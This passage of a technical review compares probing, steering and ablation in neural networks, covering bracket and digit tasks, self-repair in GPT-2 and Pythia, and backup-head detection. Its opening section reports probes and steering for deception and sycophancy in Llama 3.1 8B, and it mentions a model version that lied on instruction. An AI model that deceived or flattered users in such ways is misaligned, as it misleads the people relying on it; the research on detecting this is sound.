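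In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared detection and steering for three behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B: deception, awareness that a situation is high-stakes, and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false claim). They scaled every direction so that one unit moved the average activation for examples without the behaviour to the average for examples with it.

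On new kinds of high-stakes text, logistic regression detected best, with an AUROC of 0.774 against 0.737 for the difference of means. The steering experiment measured how far each direction moved the model's answer when asked whether a transcript was high-stakes, on a scale where 1 is the normal gap between low-stakes and high-stakes transcripts. Two units of the difference of means moved the answer by 1.34, and two units of the logistic regression direction moved it by only 0.32. The pattern was the same for deception but reversed for sycophancy, where a difference of means detected best and a direction from a probe that learned which tokens to weight steered best. The reversal may be due to the data, because the sycophantic and honest replies differed mainly in their last word. The study also did not test steering with the direction that detected sycophancy best.

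The effect of steering depended as much on the outcome measure as on the direction. Steering toward high stakes or deception changed the model's judgement of a transcript, but on new kinds of text it hardly changed another model's ratings of the steered model's replies. For sycophancy, steering by one unit of the difference of means made the model less likely to call a transcript sycophantic, yet raised the sycophancy rating of its own replies from about 1 to 9.4 out of 10. Those replies were also much less coherent, and each rating was an average over only 24 replies, scored by a single judge.

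### Why a failure to steer does not prove disuse

In Jayabahu's game, changing the bit in the prompt changes the answer, so some part of the model must use the bit even though the steering failed. The failure shows at most that pushing along that direction, at those layers and strengths, did not change the value that later computation used.

A push along a probe direction may hardly change the inputs of the components that use the bit, because the direction also cancels out other variables. The push may also be applied too late in the network. Neither of Jayabahu's directions had much effect at layer 40 of Gemma's 42 in the version that lied on instruction, although both had worked at layer 24. Other copies of the variable can also survive the push. For example, if a researcher changes only the last position, later attention heads may copy the original bit again from the prompt.

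The effects of an intervention are also harder to interpret when the network uses the bit nonlinearly. The correct answer in the game depends on the combination of the bit and the user's role, so the same change to the bit should have opposite effects with allies and rivals. A small change to the activations may not cross a threshold, and a large one may damage the text before it changes the behaviour being tested.

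The weights can help distinguish these explanations. A researcher can calculate how much the added vector changes the inputs of each later head and feed-forward unit, and compare this with the change when the bit in the prompt differs. If the vector barely changes those inputs, the experiment did not test whether the components use the bit. If it changes them about as much as a different bit in the prompt would, and in the same direction, but the answer stays the same, it becomes more plausible that those components don't use the bit, though other components may be compensating.

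## Small networks trained on fully specified tasks

Researchers rarely know every variable that a language model's task requires or every path that could carry it. Training a network from scratch on one simple task avoids much of this difficulty. Researchers can list each quantity that a sensible solution might compute, calculate its true value for any input, and vary it while holding the others fixed. The network can also be small enough to test every path between positions. If the information that can be decoded from such a network differs from the information it uses, a vague concept or an overlooked component can't explain the difference.

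Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed using artificial networks to test the methods that neuroscientists apply to brains. Different methods give different accounts of the same recordings, and an account can be satisfying without being true. Lindsay would grade methods by their results. From worst to best, a method can produce a result that nobody can interpret, offer some intuition but suggest no experiment, suggest an experiment, or suggest an experiment that then comes out as predicted. In an artificial network, researchers can nearly always run the experiment, and they can't blame a failure on unrecorded inputs or an unknown readout.

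Lindsay prefers networks whose algorithm nobody knows, because researchers who already know the algorithm may be guided by that knowledge instead of by the method. Fully specified tasks partly address this concern, because the researcher knows which variables could be useful but not which ones the trained network uses.

### Ablating the units that probes rank highest

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, ran a test of this kind on four large image classifiers, including AlexNet. They sorted each layer's units into 16 groups of equal size by average activity and by selectivity, the difference between a unit's average response to a class of images and its average response to other classes. They trained a linear probe on each group, then set the group's units to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

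Probes did best on the groups of units most selective for or against a class, but ablating units selective against a class did not stop the network from recognizing it. Ablation did the most damage when the group was both highly selective for the class and highly active. In one layer of AlexNet, ablating such a group lowered the correct answer for bookcases by nearly 300 places in the network's ranking. For juncos, a kind of small bird, the drop did not exceed 60 places in any layer.

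The method of ablation probably explains part of this pattern. Units selective against a class have relatively low activations on images of that class, so setting them to zero changes little. Later units could still use those low activations as evidence for the class, but testing this would require raising them. Zeroing highly active units also changes the activations more than zeroing weakly active ones. The study is good evidence against ranking units by probe results alone, but it can't determine which variables the classifiers compute, because nobody can list all the variables useful for recognizing photographs.

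### Matching brackets

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on strings of brackets. The basic task had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. Brackets must close in the reverse of their opening order, so after "([{" the only closing bracket allowed is "}".

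The researchers looked for three variables. Depth is the number of brackets still open, which for "([{}])" runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. Distance is how far apart two brackets are in the tree that the nesting forms. The third variable is the innermost open bracket, which determines which closing bracket is allowed.

A probe on the residual stream identified the innermost open bracket every time. The correlation between predicted and true values was 0.67 for depth and only 0.35 for distance. Distance was at best weakly decodable, since the probe's predictions were less accurate than always guessing the average. Depth was easier to decode in four harder versions of the task, with up to 40 types of bracket or nesting up to 18 deep.

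Sharma and colleagues then intervened. In the harder versions, deleting the depth probe's directions from the stream cost no accuracy. For distance, they compared the probe's directions with random ones in a 64-dimensional stream:

| Directions deleted | Accuracy lost, distance probe's directions | Accuracy lost, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
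| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

The random directions did more damage than the distance probe's main directions at every size, so the probe's main directions contain less of what the network needs at that point in the stream than random directions do.

Attention told a different story. In the second layer, a closing bracket gives at least 98 per cent of its attention to the matching opening bracket, compared with under 2 per cent if it attended to all positions equally. Sharma and colleagues masked this one connection, or edge, by forcing its attention to zero. Accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart fell by 0.967, whereas masking a random edge lowered it by 0.014. (The random edges are an easy comparison, since they carry almost no attention in the first place.)

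They found a similar result in sentences built from a template, where the network had to match a verb to a singular or plural subject despite other nouns in between. In three of four training runs, masking the edge from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, part of the information passed through the first layer, so they had to mask both edges.

The edge is clearly necessary, but its effect is hard to compare directly with the effects for depth and distance, because the researchers deleted directions for depth and distance but masked an edge for the innermost open bracket. When they also deleted the probe's direction for the innermost bracket from the stream, the effect was far smaller than that of masking the edge. They take this as a sign that the network uses the variable in its attention pattern and not in the stream. But the final stream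 is the only input to the unembedding, and the right answer depends on the type of the innermost bracket, so the stream must contain the type and the unembedding must use it. The small effect therefore shows that deleting a probe's direction can fail to reveal that the network uses a variable.

### The directions that seemed idle

In an appendix to the study, Sharma and colleagues passed the probe directions that had seemed unimportant through the second layer's query and key matrices, then deleted the resulting directions from the queries and keys. Attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 with 8 directions deleted and 0.89 with 32. They conclude that the attention head probably does use the decoded information to compute where to attend.

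This makes sense of the earlier null result. The probes were trained on the output of the last layer, so the network may have used the variable before the researchers deleted it, as with phrase boundaries in BERT.

The query and key experiment probably exaggerates the dependence, though. After passing the probe directions through a matrix, the method rescales them to length 1, then deletes everything the query contains along them. If the query matrix turns a probe direction into (0.01, 0), moving the stream one unit along that direction changes the query's first entry by only 0.01. Yet the method deletes that whole entry, even if other directions in the stream supply nearly all of it. The study also reports no comparison with random directions for this test, even though random deletions did so much damage in the stream and deleting 32 directions removes half of a 64-dimensional query. The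 probe directions also come from a later point in the network than the matrices applied to them.

*Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) proved that two layers are enough for the bracket task, with a network built by hand that shows how depth could guide attention. The first layer calculates the depth at each position, and the second uses depth to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The network stores depth as an angle, so the dot product of a query and a key is the cosine of the difference between their angles, which is highest when the depths are equal.

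With a maximum depth of 4, for example, depths 1, 2 and 3 become angles of about 11, 27 and 45 degrees. A query for depth 2 gives scores of 0.965, 1 and 0.949 for depths 1, 2 and 3. If the weights multiply these scores by 100, the position at depth 2 gets about 97 per cent of the attention. Depth determines the answer, even though the head does not copy the depth anywhere.

A check of the read-in weights could show whether the trained networks work in a similar way:

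1. Find the encoding direction of depth in the stream that enters the second layer. Inputs such as "()[" and "(([" help, because they have the same length and the same innermost bracket but depths of 1 and 3.
2. Pass the direction through the query and key matrices together, and calculate how much a change in depth alters the score of the matching bracket relative to the others.
3. Pass it through the value and output matrices to find out how much of it the head copies, and then through the rest of the network to the unembedding.

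If depth only guides attention, the effect in step 2 should be large and the effect in step 3 small. That pattern would explain both of the study's results without rescaling any directions. If both effects were small, the large drop in attention would probably be an artifact of the method.

Checking a single matrix would not be enough to tell what a transformer computes. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that two transformers can share any one weight matrix and still compute different functions. They produced the two transformers by starting with a large network with random weights and deleting different weights outside that matrix. The same matrix can therefore affect the output differently depending on what supplies its input and what follows it.

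They also found that bracket networks need not attend to the matching bracket. Their task used two types of bracket and a maximum depth of 4. Networks trained from different random starting points had attention patterns that differed almost as much as random patterns do, although every network was at least 97 per cent accurate. Even networks forced to attend equally to all earlier positions could exceed 99 per cent. This works if the contributions of each opening bracket and its partner cancel, leaving only those of the brackets still open. In such a network, no single edge would have the importance that Sharma and colleagues found. One of Sharma and colleagues' own training runs also reached comparable accuracy with the crucial attention in the first layer.

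### Extracting a digit

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, chose a task with an obvious series of intermediate steps. Given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, the network must report the digit in that position when N is written in base B:

```
answer = floor(N / B^D) mod B
```

If N is 500, B is 7 and D is 2, the steps are to square 7 to get 49, divide 500 by 49 to get about 10.2, round down to 10, and take the remainder after dividing 10 by 7, which is 3. Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The transformers were right 99.83 per cent of the time on combinations of numbers and bases held out from training.

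Linear probes supported the idea that the networks follow these steps. At the position of D, which comes after N and B in the prompt, R² (the share of a variable's variance that a probe predicts) was 1.00 for B^D and 0.96 for the quotient, with or without rounding. Near the end of the network, probes at the positions that produce the output decoded the final answer with an R² of 0.94. A linear model given only the raw values of N, B and D reached 0.25 to 0.50.

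But masking attention from the output positions to the position of D gave results that don't fit the probes. The quotient was easiest to decode after layer 2, counting from zero. When Darade and Thorat masked this attention in layers 4 to 9, accuracy stayed at 99.75 per cent, and when they masked it in layers 2 to 9, accuracy was still 91 per cent. When they also masked it in layer 1, where attention takes its input from the output of layer 0, accuracy fell to 35 per cent. The output positions therefore depend mainly on information available very early at the position of D.

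To find out what information the output positions take from the position of D, they ran the network on one prompt but replaced the keys and values that the output positions take from that position with those from a second prompt. The answer never changed when the second prompt had a different N or B, even though the quotient depends on both. When the prompts differed only in D, 99.84 per cent of answers matched the second prompt. So although the position of D contains the quotient, the output positions effectively take only D from it.

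This is a much better test than deleting a probe direction. It leaves the path intact, supplies values the network produces on ordinary prompts, and doesn't depend on any fitted direction. It can still miss a quotient that the network would use only if another path failed. (Such backups are another reason why ablations can have no effect.)

Darade and Thorat also searched for a small set of attention paths that could do the task alone. They worked backward from the output and kept paths whose removal appreciably lowered accuracy. The resulting circuits contained about a fifth of the candidate connections and were 93.4 per cent accurate. N, B and D travelled to the output positions along mostly separate paths. The three circuits contained 18 different paths in total, 17 of which appeared in all three. The search doesn't guarantee a unique or minimal circuit, so the networks may have others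 that work equally well.

Darade and Thorat show quite convincingly that the network does not produce its answer by passing on the quotient decoded at the position of D. The network might still use the formula, however. N, B and D come together at the output positions, and Darade and Thorat did not work out how the network combines them, so it might calculate a quotient there.

### What untrained networks already contain

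When Darade and Thorat probed the same networks with their initial random weights, they could already decode the intermediate quantities with substantial accuracy, in some cases nearly as well as after training. For the quotient at the position of D, training closed at most a third of the gap between the untrained network's R² and a perfect score, compared with up to 89 per cent for the final answer at the output positions.

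A random network mixes its inputs in many nonlinear ways, and a probe can use any of hundreds of the results. The probing data also came from only about ten bases, so B^D took perhaps a few dozen different values. The same combinations of B and D could appear in both the probe's training and test data, and a probe with 384 inputs may have come close to memorizing the value of each one.

Similar results hold for images. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that colour was perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. On another set of images, shape and texture were each decodable from the same untrained layer with over 60 per cent accuracy, where chance was 4.3 per cent.

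An untrained network is a useful baseline for a probe, and a stricter one than shuffled labels. It shows how much of the probe's success comes from the architecture and the inputs. But comparing the trained network with it can't establish whether the trained network uses a variable. The network may learn to use a variable that was decodable before training, and training may also make a variable more decodable even though the network doesn't need it.

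### Decoding a probability distribution

Neuroscientists are particularly interested in whether brains represent uncertainty. Someone who estimates an object's position from sight and touch should give more weight to whichever is more reliable at the moment. The ideal calculation yields a posterior, which assigns a probability to each possible position given the evidence. Orhan and Ma argued in 2017 that networks learn to represent posteriors even when trained only to give good estimates.

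In *When sufficiency is insufficient*, Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) object that the network's inputs already determine the posterior, so decoding it may be another case of "decoding from the retina", a mistake they call the "readout fallacy". Their networks received the activity of two groups of 50 noisy simulated neurons and had to estimate either one stimulus that drove both groups or the sum of two separate stimuli. The strength and reliability of each group's response varied together from trial to trial.

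Researchers trained one probe to recover the posterior from the network's hidden layer and another to recover the original inputs. For comparison, they built a "copycat" network that copies its inputs into the hidden layer and another whose hidden layer encodes only the posterior. Both probes did well on the trained networks, most of which had discarded no more of the input than the copycat. The copycat could also pass an earlier test, in which researchers attach a trained hidden layer to a network that receives a third source of evidence.

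Recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next, did no better at tracking a moving quantity through noisy measurements. They discarded some older input, but far less than an ideal solution would. Their posteriors were also harder to decode than those of either comparison network. This was true even with only five hidden units, too few to store all the measurements needed. *Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks* (2025), a shorter account of the work with the simulated neurons, connects the requirement to discard irrelevant input with the invariance condition that Pohl and colleagues describe.

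This shows that decoding a posterior is weak evidence that a network computes one. But a layer that keeps its inputs may also contain a posterior that later units use, with the remaining information in those units' null space. Kalburge and Lengyel allow for this with a weaker criterion, which requires only that the posterior be easy to extract with a linear readout. The trained networks did not consistently meet this criterion either. For the sum of two stimuli, the gap between linear and nonlinear probes was about the same after training as before.

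Knowing the weights partly shows which information a network can use. The networks that received the simulated neurons' activity had 200 hidden units and computed the estimate as a single weighted sum of those units' activity. Only one direction in the hidden layer can therefore affect the output, however much of the posterior's width and shape a probe recovers from the other 199 dimensions. Lampinen and colleagues similarly note that only two dimensions of the last hidden layer can affect behaviour in their network with an easy and a hard feature.

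### What small networks cannot show about large ones

These studies prove that a network can contain a decodable intermediate step of an algorithm without passing it on as that algorithm would. They can't show how often this happens in large models. A network trained on one task has no other use for the quantities it computes, whereas a language model may use a variable to answer one question but not another. Sharma and colleagues also point out that finding a single matching token favours attention concentrated on one edge. Tasks that combine several variables might show a weaker separation between decoding and use. The digit task combines several variables, but how the network combines them remains unexplained.

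Large models also lack the main advantage of these designs, a complete list of candidate variables. For language models, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) instead uses sparse autoencoder features to compare what a probe relies on with what the model's output is sensitive to, as measured by gradients. Ablating the shared features flipped the model's output substantially more often than ablating the same number of random features or of features important only to the probe. Ablating the probe-only features changed the probe's prediction but not the model's behaviour. The small networks showed the same separation between decoding and use, although features that don't affect the tested behaviour could still affect other behaviours.

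## Why removing a component can hide its use

Ablation can fail to show that a network uses a component, even though it looks like the most direct test of use. When a researcher removes the component and runs the network again, the output may hardly change because another component does the same job or because later components compensate for the loss.

An OR gate is the simplest case. It outputs 1 if either of its two inputs, a and b, is 1. When both are 1, removing either one (setting it to 0) leaves the output at 1, and removing both changes it to 0. Someone who tested the inputs one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when each of two causes is enough to produce it. If only a is 1, removing it changes the output, so the same ablation can give different results on different inputs.

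In the OR gate, b stays the same when a is removed, but in self-repair, later components change their activity after the ablation.

### The name-mover heads of GPT-2 Small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found the best-known example in indirect object identification, the "John and Mary" task, where the model has to name the person who receives the drink. The paper identified a circuit made up of 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads. At the end of this circuit, three name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

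The model's margin, the logit of the right name minus that of the other name, averaged 3.56. When the researchers replaced the output of all three name movers with an average, the margin fell by only 5 per cent because other heads had taken over the copying. The researchers picked out the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the ablation and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these behave much like name movers, two copy both names about equally, and two favour the wrong name.

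*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same heads, this time setting their outputs to zero. The intact model's margin on the paper's prompts was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Fall in margin, adding up single removals | Fall in margin, removing all at once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group does little damage, but removing both does 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the single removals. The model only partly behaves like an OR gate, since about half the margin remains when all eleven heads are removed.

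Gong and colleagues also split the margin into each group's direct contribution:

| Source | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Total margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The rest of the margin comes from parts of the model other than attention heads. The backups' contribution rises by 1.11 and the other heads' by 1.16, so the backups account for only about half of the compensation among heads. When the researchers removed the name movers and held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups' response was preserving part of the margin.

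The model relies substantially on the name movers, even though the drop was only 0.28. In the intact model, their direct contribution is nearly as large as the whole margin. In another test, Wang and colleagues changed only what each name mover sends directly to the output, replacing it with its value from a sentence with other names. The drop was large because the replacement didn't reach the heads that could have compensated.

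### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a much larger model, with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each attention layer, they replaced the output at the last token with outputs from 15 other prompts. They compared two measures of the layer's importance to the model's top answer. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the answer's logit with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when later layers can change in response.

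For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers that depend on the missing output. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less after an ablation.

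The two responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. They were also quite regular, and at layer 23 a straight line relating the lost direct effect to the compensation explained 92 per cent of the variance. Most of the compensation came from attention in the early layers, but by layer 23 almost all of it came from feed-forward layers.

A total effect of zero is ambiguous, as a toy model from the same study illustrates. A component's activation x normally equals the input u, and the output is x plus a later component's response. In one version the response is always −x, which erases x. In the other, the response is 0 while x equals u, and u otherwise. Suppose u is 3:

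| Value of x | Output with erasure | Output with self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (normal) | 0 | 3 |
| 0 (ablated) | 0 | 3 |
| 5 (changed) | 0 | 8 |

Ablation doesn't change the output in either version. With erasure, the output doesn't depend on x, so the network doesn't use it. With self-repair, changing x to 5 changes the output, so the network uses x by the definition given at the start. Replacing a value with a different one can therefore reveal use that removing it hides, although backups in real networks may respond to a replacement too.

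### Copy suppression

Part of the compensation in GPT-2 Small comes from heads that normally work against the right answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of them, head 7 in layer 10, and explained most of what it does on ordinary text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", the head works as follows:

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already occurred, here "love".
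2. The head's query matches that prediction, so the head attends back to "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

The weights support this account. A query built from each token's unembedding row matched the same token's key better than any other key for 95.7 per cent of the vocabulary. In 84.7 per cent of cases, a token the head attends to is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. An ablation that kept only this mechanism preserved 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

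In the "John and Mary" task, the name movers predict "Mary", and the suppressing heads lower its logit. Removing the name movers weakens this prediction, so the suppressing heads subtract less and the margin partly recovers. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of the self-repair in this task to two suppressing heads. The backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers predict it, so removing the name movers makes the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it.

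Attention heads that suppress predictions can also compensate for one another. If the head in layer 10 is removed, the unwanted prediction reaches layer 11, where another head suppresses it more strongly than usual.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the repair exactly among its sources. When they removed the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to the right name, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits of the margin. Of this, 0.51 came from increased contributions elsewhere, 0.32 from weaker suppression and about 0.14 from normalization.

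They then compared Pythia models of different sizes, removing enough heads in each to take away 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model ended with a slightly larger margin than before, while the 12-billion-parameter model did not recover 0.38 of the 0.5 logits. One reason is that the smaller model normally suppresses the right name by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the larger one, so reducing that suppression can offset a much larger loss. On this task, ablation therefore gives a more accurate picture of the larger model. It is unclear whether this holds for other tasks.

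Repair also occurred after milder damage. Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten such heads in the 410-million-parameter model at low precision, with deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the margin fell by only 0.54.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Most of this evidence comes from narrow tasks or from removing whole layers. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed one head at a time from several Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models and tested them on varied text like that used in training, with a million tokens for the smaller models. They defined self-repair as the gap between the change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's direct effect. If a head that directly contributes 0.5 to the logit is removed and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

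Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually partial and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. For some heads, the size of the contribution barely predicted the effect of removing the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no single mechanism was likely to fully explain self-repair, and described two that contribute to it.

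The first is normalization. Let S be the number by which it divides the final residual stream in the intact run, and S′ the same number after the ablation. If nothing else responds, then:

```
change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect
```

A head that helps predict the right token often writes in roughly the same direction as other components, so removing it shortens the stream. S′ is then smaller than S, and normalization enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the correct logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has compensated for the head's removal. This rescaling also explains why even heads in the last layer of Pythia models showed self-repair, though no head or feed-forward layer comes after them.

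Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as rough, because they used only the tokens where each head mattered most and had to cap extreme values. Normalization may contribute much less elsewhere. In a true-or-false task, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attribute at most 4.5 per cent of compensation to it. They argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensation comes from a fixed response already present in the intact model.

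In the second mechanism, a few feed-forward neurons partly erase what earlier heads write. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama 7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most important neuron alone made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases examined. The neurons involved differ between prompts. For one head in a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

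"Self-repair" is a slightly misleading name for this second mechanism. The head's net effect in the intact network is 0.3x, and ablation measures it correctly. The direct effect, x, overstates how much the output depends on the head. When there is a backup head, by contrast, ablation understates how much the ablated head contributed to the original output.

### How the replacement value changes the result

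Researchers who ablate a component have to replace its output with another value. Suppose a head's output varies between 3 and 5, with an average of 4, and a later unit has learned to subtract 4 from it. The result normally lies between −1 and 1.

| Ablation | Replacement | Input to the later unit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −4 |
| Mean | 4 | 0 |
| Resampled | the head's output on another prompt | between −1 and 1 |

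Zero ablation gives the unit an input it never receives on real text, so some of the damage may be unrelated to the information the head carries. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy, so they replaced activations with their averages instead of zeros.

An average keeps whatever is constant across the prompts it comes from, so the choice of prompts matters. Every sentence in the "John and Mary" task repeats one name, so an average over those sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which the model needs for the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with the same structure but three different names. Resampling uses outputs that the head actually produces, but the result depends on which other prompt supplies them, so a stable estimate requires many samples.

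The choice of ablation method also affects self-repair. Rushing and Nanda measured S/S′ on the tokens where one head in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model mattered most. The ratio was above 1 on 91 per cent of these tokens when they resampled the head's output, on 99 per cent when they replaced it with the mean, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. For another head in the last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing to it. Other heads showed little difference between the methods.

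Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization factor fixed. Neither fully solves the problem, because even a resampled output can produce a combination of activations that no real text would. Ahmad and colleagues describe zero, mean and resample ablation as uncontrolled doses of the same intervention. For example, replacing an output with its mean may remove most of a signal on one prompt and very little on another.

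### Why undamaged networks show repair

Nobody ablates a language model during training or ordinary use, so it is puzzling that models can compensate for ablations. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as the cause, since it trains networks to work without some of their parts. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, but McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model that was not. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for self-repair, though it may contribute to it in GPT-2.

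McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead that training updates may occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that can cope with such failures, much as dropout does. They have not tested this.

Another proposal, the iterative inference hypothesis, is that the residual stream holds a guess at the next token, which each layer refines. For example, several heads may be able to copy a name. On this account, the earliest one copies it and leaves a signal that the name has been copied, so later heads do not respond. If the earliest head is removed, that signal is missing, and a later head copies the name instead.

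Rushing and Nanda report some evidence for this hypothesis. The backup name movers copy names on other kinds of text even in an intact model, and they also start to copy names when given the residual stream from before the name movers acted. In GPT-2 Medium, adding one head's output back to its own input made it contribute less, as would happen if heads did less when their work was already done. However, other components don't seem to compensate when previous-token heads or induction heads are removed, although this evidence is only anecdotal. The hypothesis is plausible for tasks that many heads can do, but it probably doesn't describe circuits in which each step depends on a specific earlier one.

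Self-repair may also be a by-product of copy suppression, which improves predictions on ordinary text. Removing the direct effect of the head in layer 10 turned GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models first favour the right name too strongly and then correct themselves. In the four smaller Pythia models, the logit lens showed the margin rising above its final value partway through the network, while in the two largest it peaked at the output. The excess and the suppression also tended to develop together during training, but this doesn't establish that one causes the other.

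*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablations in an image model with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the removed block computed. It found that compensation depended on what the block computed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

### Why the weights do not settle the matter

Anyone who has all of a network's weights can calculate exactly what it will do after any ablation. McGrath and colleagues point out that they know their model's causal structure with complete certainty, down to each parameter. But they lack a way to tell which of its billions of parameters matter for a given question and what those parameters mean.

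The weights can show that a name mover's output reaches the queries of a backup head. Whether the backup compensates depends on the prompt, because attention depends on every token and feed-forward units have thresholds. Even a careful analysis of the weights can miss the relevant signal. McDougall and colleagues expected the backups to respond to the part of the name movers' output that lies along the unembedding row for "Mary", since this part helped explain the suppressing heads. But for most backups, removing it from the change in their input made little difference, so the signal that controls those backups lies mostly in other directions.

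Testing every combination isn't practical either. A computer can easily test the 10,296 pairs of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, but there are about 9 quadrillion sets of eleven, the number of name movers and backups combined. Wang and colleagues faced this problem when checking their own circuit. By itself, the circuit reproduced 87 per cent of the model's margin. If it were complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should have left similar margins. This was true for randomly chosen sets and for whole groups of heads, but a search found sets for which the two margins differed by as much as 3.09, compared with the model's original margin of 3.56.

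Local measurements can miss a component's use, just as single ablations can. In the OR gate, the derivative of the output with respect to a is 1 − b, which is zero when b is 1. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, derivative and ablation effect in the intact network.

Even so, self-repair is usually incomplete, and Rushing and Nanda note that a few components tend to matter far more than the rest. Ablation will therefore still identify many of the important ones, even if it underestimates their importance. Researchers with access to the network can also measure a component's direct effect separately, hold later components fixed, or remove several at once. They can look for backups by removing the components known to do the job and checking which others now matter more when ablated.

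## Finding backup components and predicting compensation

Gong and colleagues turned the search for backups into a score, which they call conditional co-ablation. The components already known to do a job form the primary set. The score compares the effect of ablating a candidate in the network without the primary set and in the intact network:

```
score = size of candidate's ablation effect with the primary set removed
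        − size of candidate's ablation effect with the primary set in place
```

The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by each token's probability in the intact model and averaged over prompts. This measure covers the whole vocabulary, so the researcher doesn't need to know the right answer. A component that matters equally in both networks scores zero.

Gong and colleagues tested the score on the "John and Mary" task in GPT-2 Small, with the three name movers as the primary set and the other 141 heads as candidates. It separated the eight known backups from the rest with an AUROC of 0.941. The best method that used only the intact network reached 0.665. Measuring the effect of ablating each candidate after removing the name movers, without subtracting its effect in the intact network, gave 0.758, so the subtraction improved the separation. The ranking was less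 accurate at the top, with only four of the eight known backups in the top eight and about six in the top 20.

The score could just pick out heads that respond to any damage. To test this, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the name movers in layer depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. With the 16 best matches as primary sets, the AUROC averaged about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. A single name mover gave an AUROC of 0.94, so the primary set doesn't have to be complete. Adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the AUROC to 0.74.

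The evidence from other models is weaker, because nobody has an independent list of their backups. In eight models with up to 8 billion parameters, Gong and colleagues removed four induction heads together with ten heads chosen by the score, then measured how much worse the model predicted the second copy of a repeated random text. The ten chosen heads did more damage than ten random ones in every model. But heads chosen by ordinary single ablation did even more damage in three of the eight, and one gradient method that used only the intact network slightly outperformed the score on average. So far, the score has shown a large advantage only in the circuit where the backups were already known.

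### What measurements of the intact network can miss

Gong and colleagues use a small example to prove that, in the intact network, a dormant backup can look just like an irrelevant component. In it, q is 1 when the primary set is in place and 0 when it is removed. Two candidates, b and n, each have an activation of 1, which ablation sets to 0.

```
output = q + (1 − q) × b
```

The output doesn't depend on n at all. In the intact network q is 1, so the term with b disappears:

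| Measurement | b | n |
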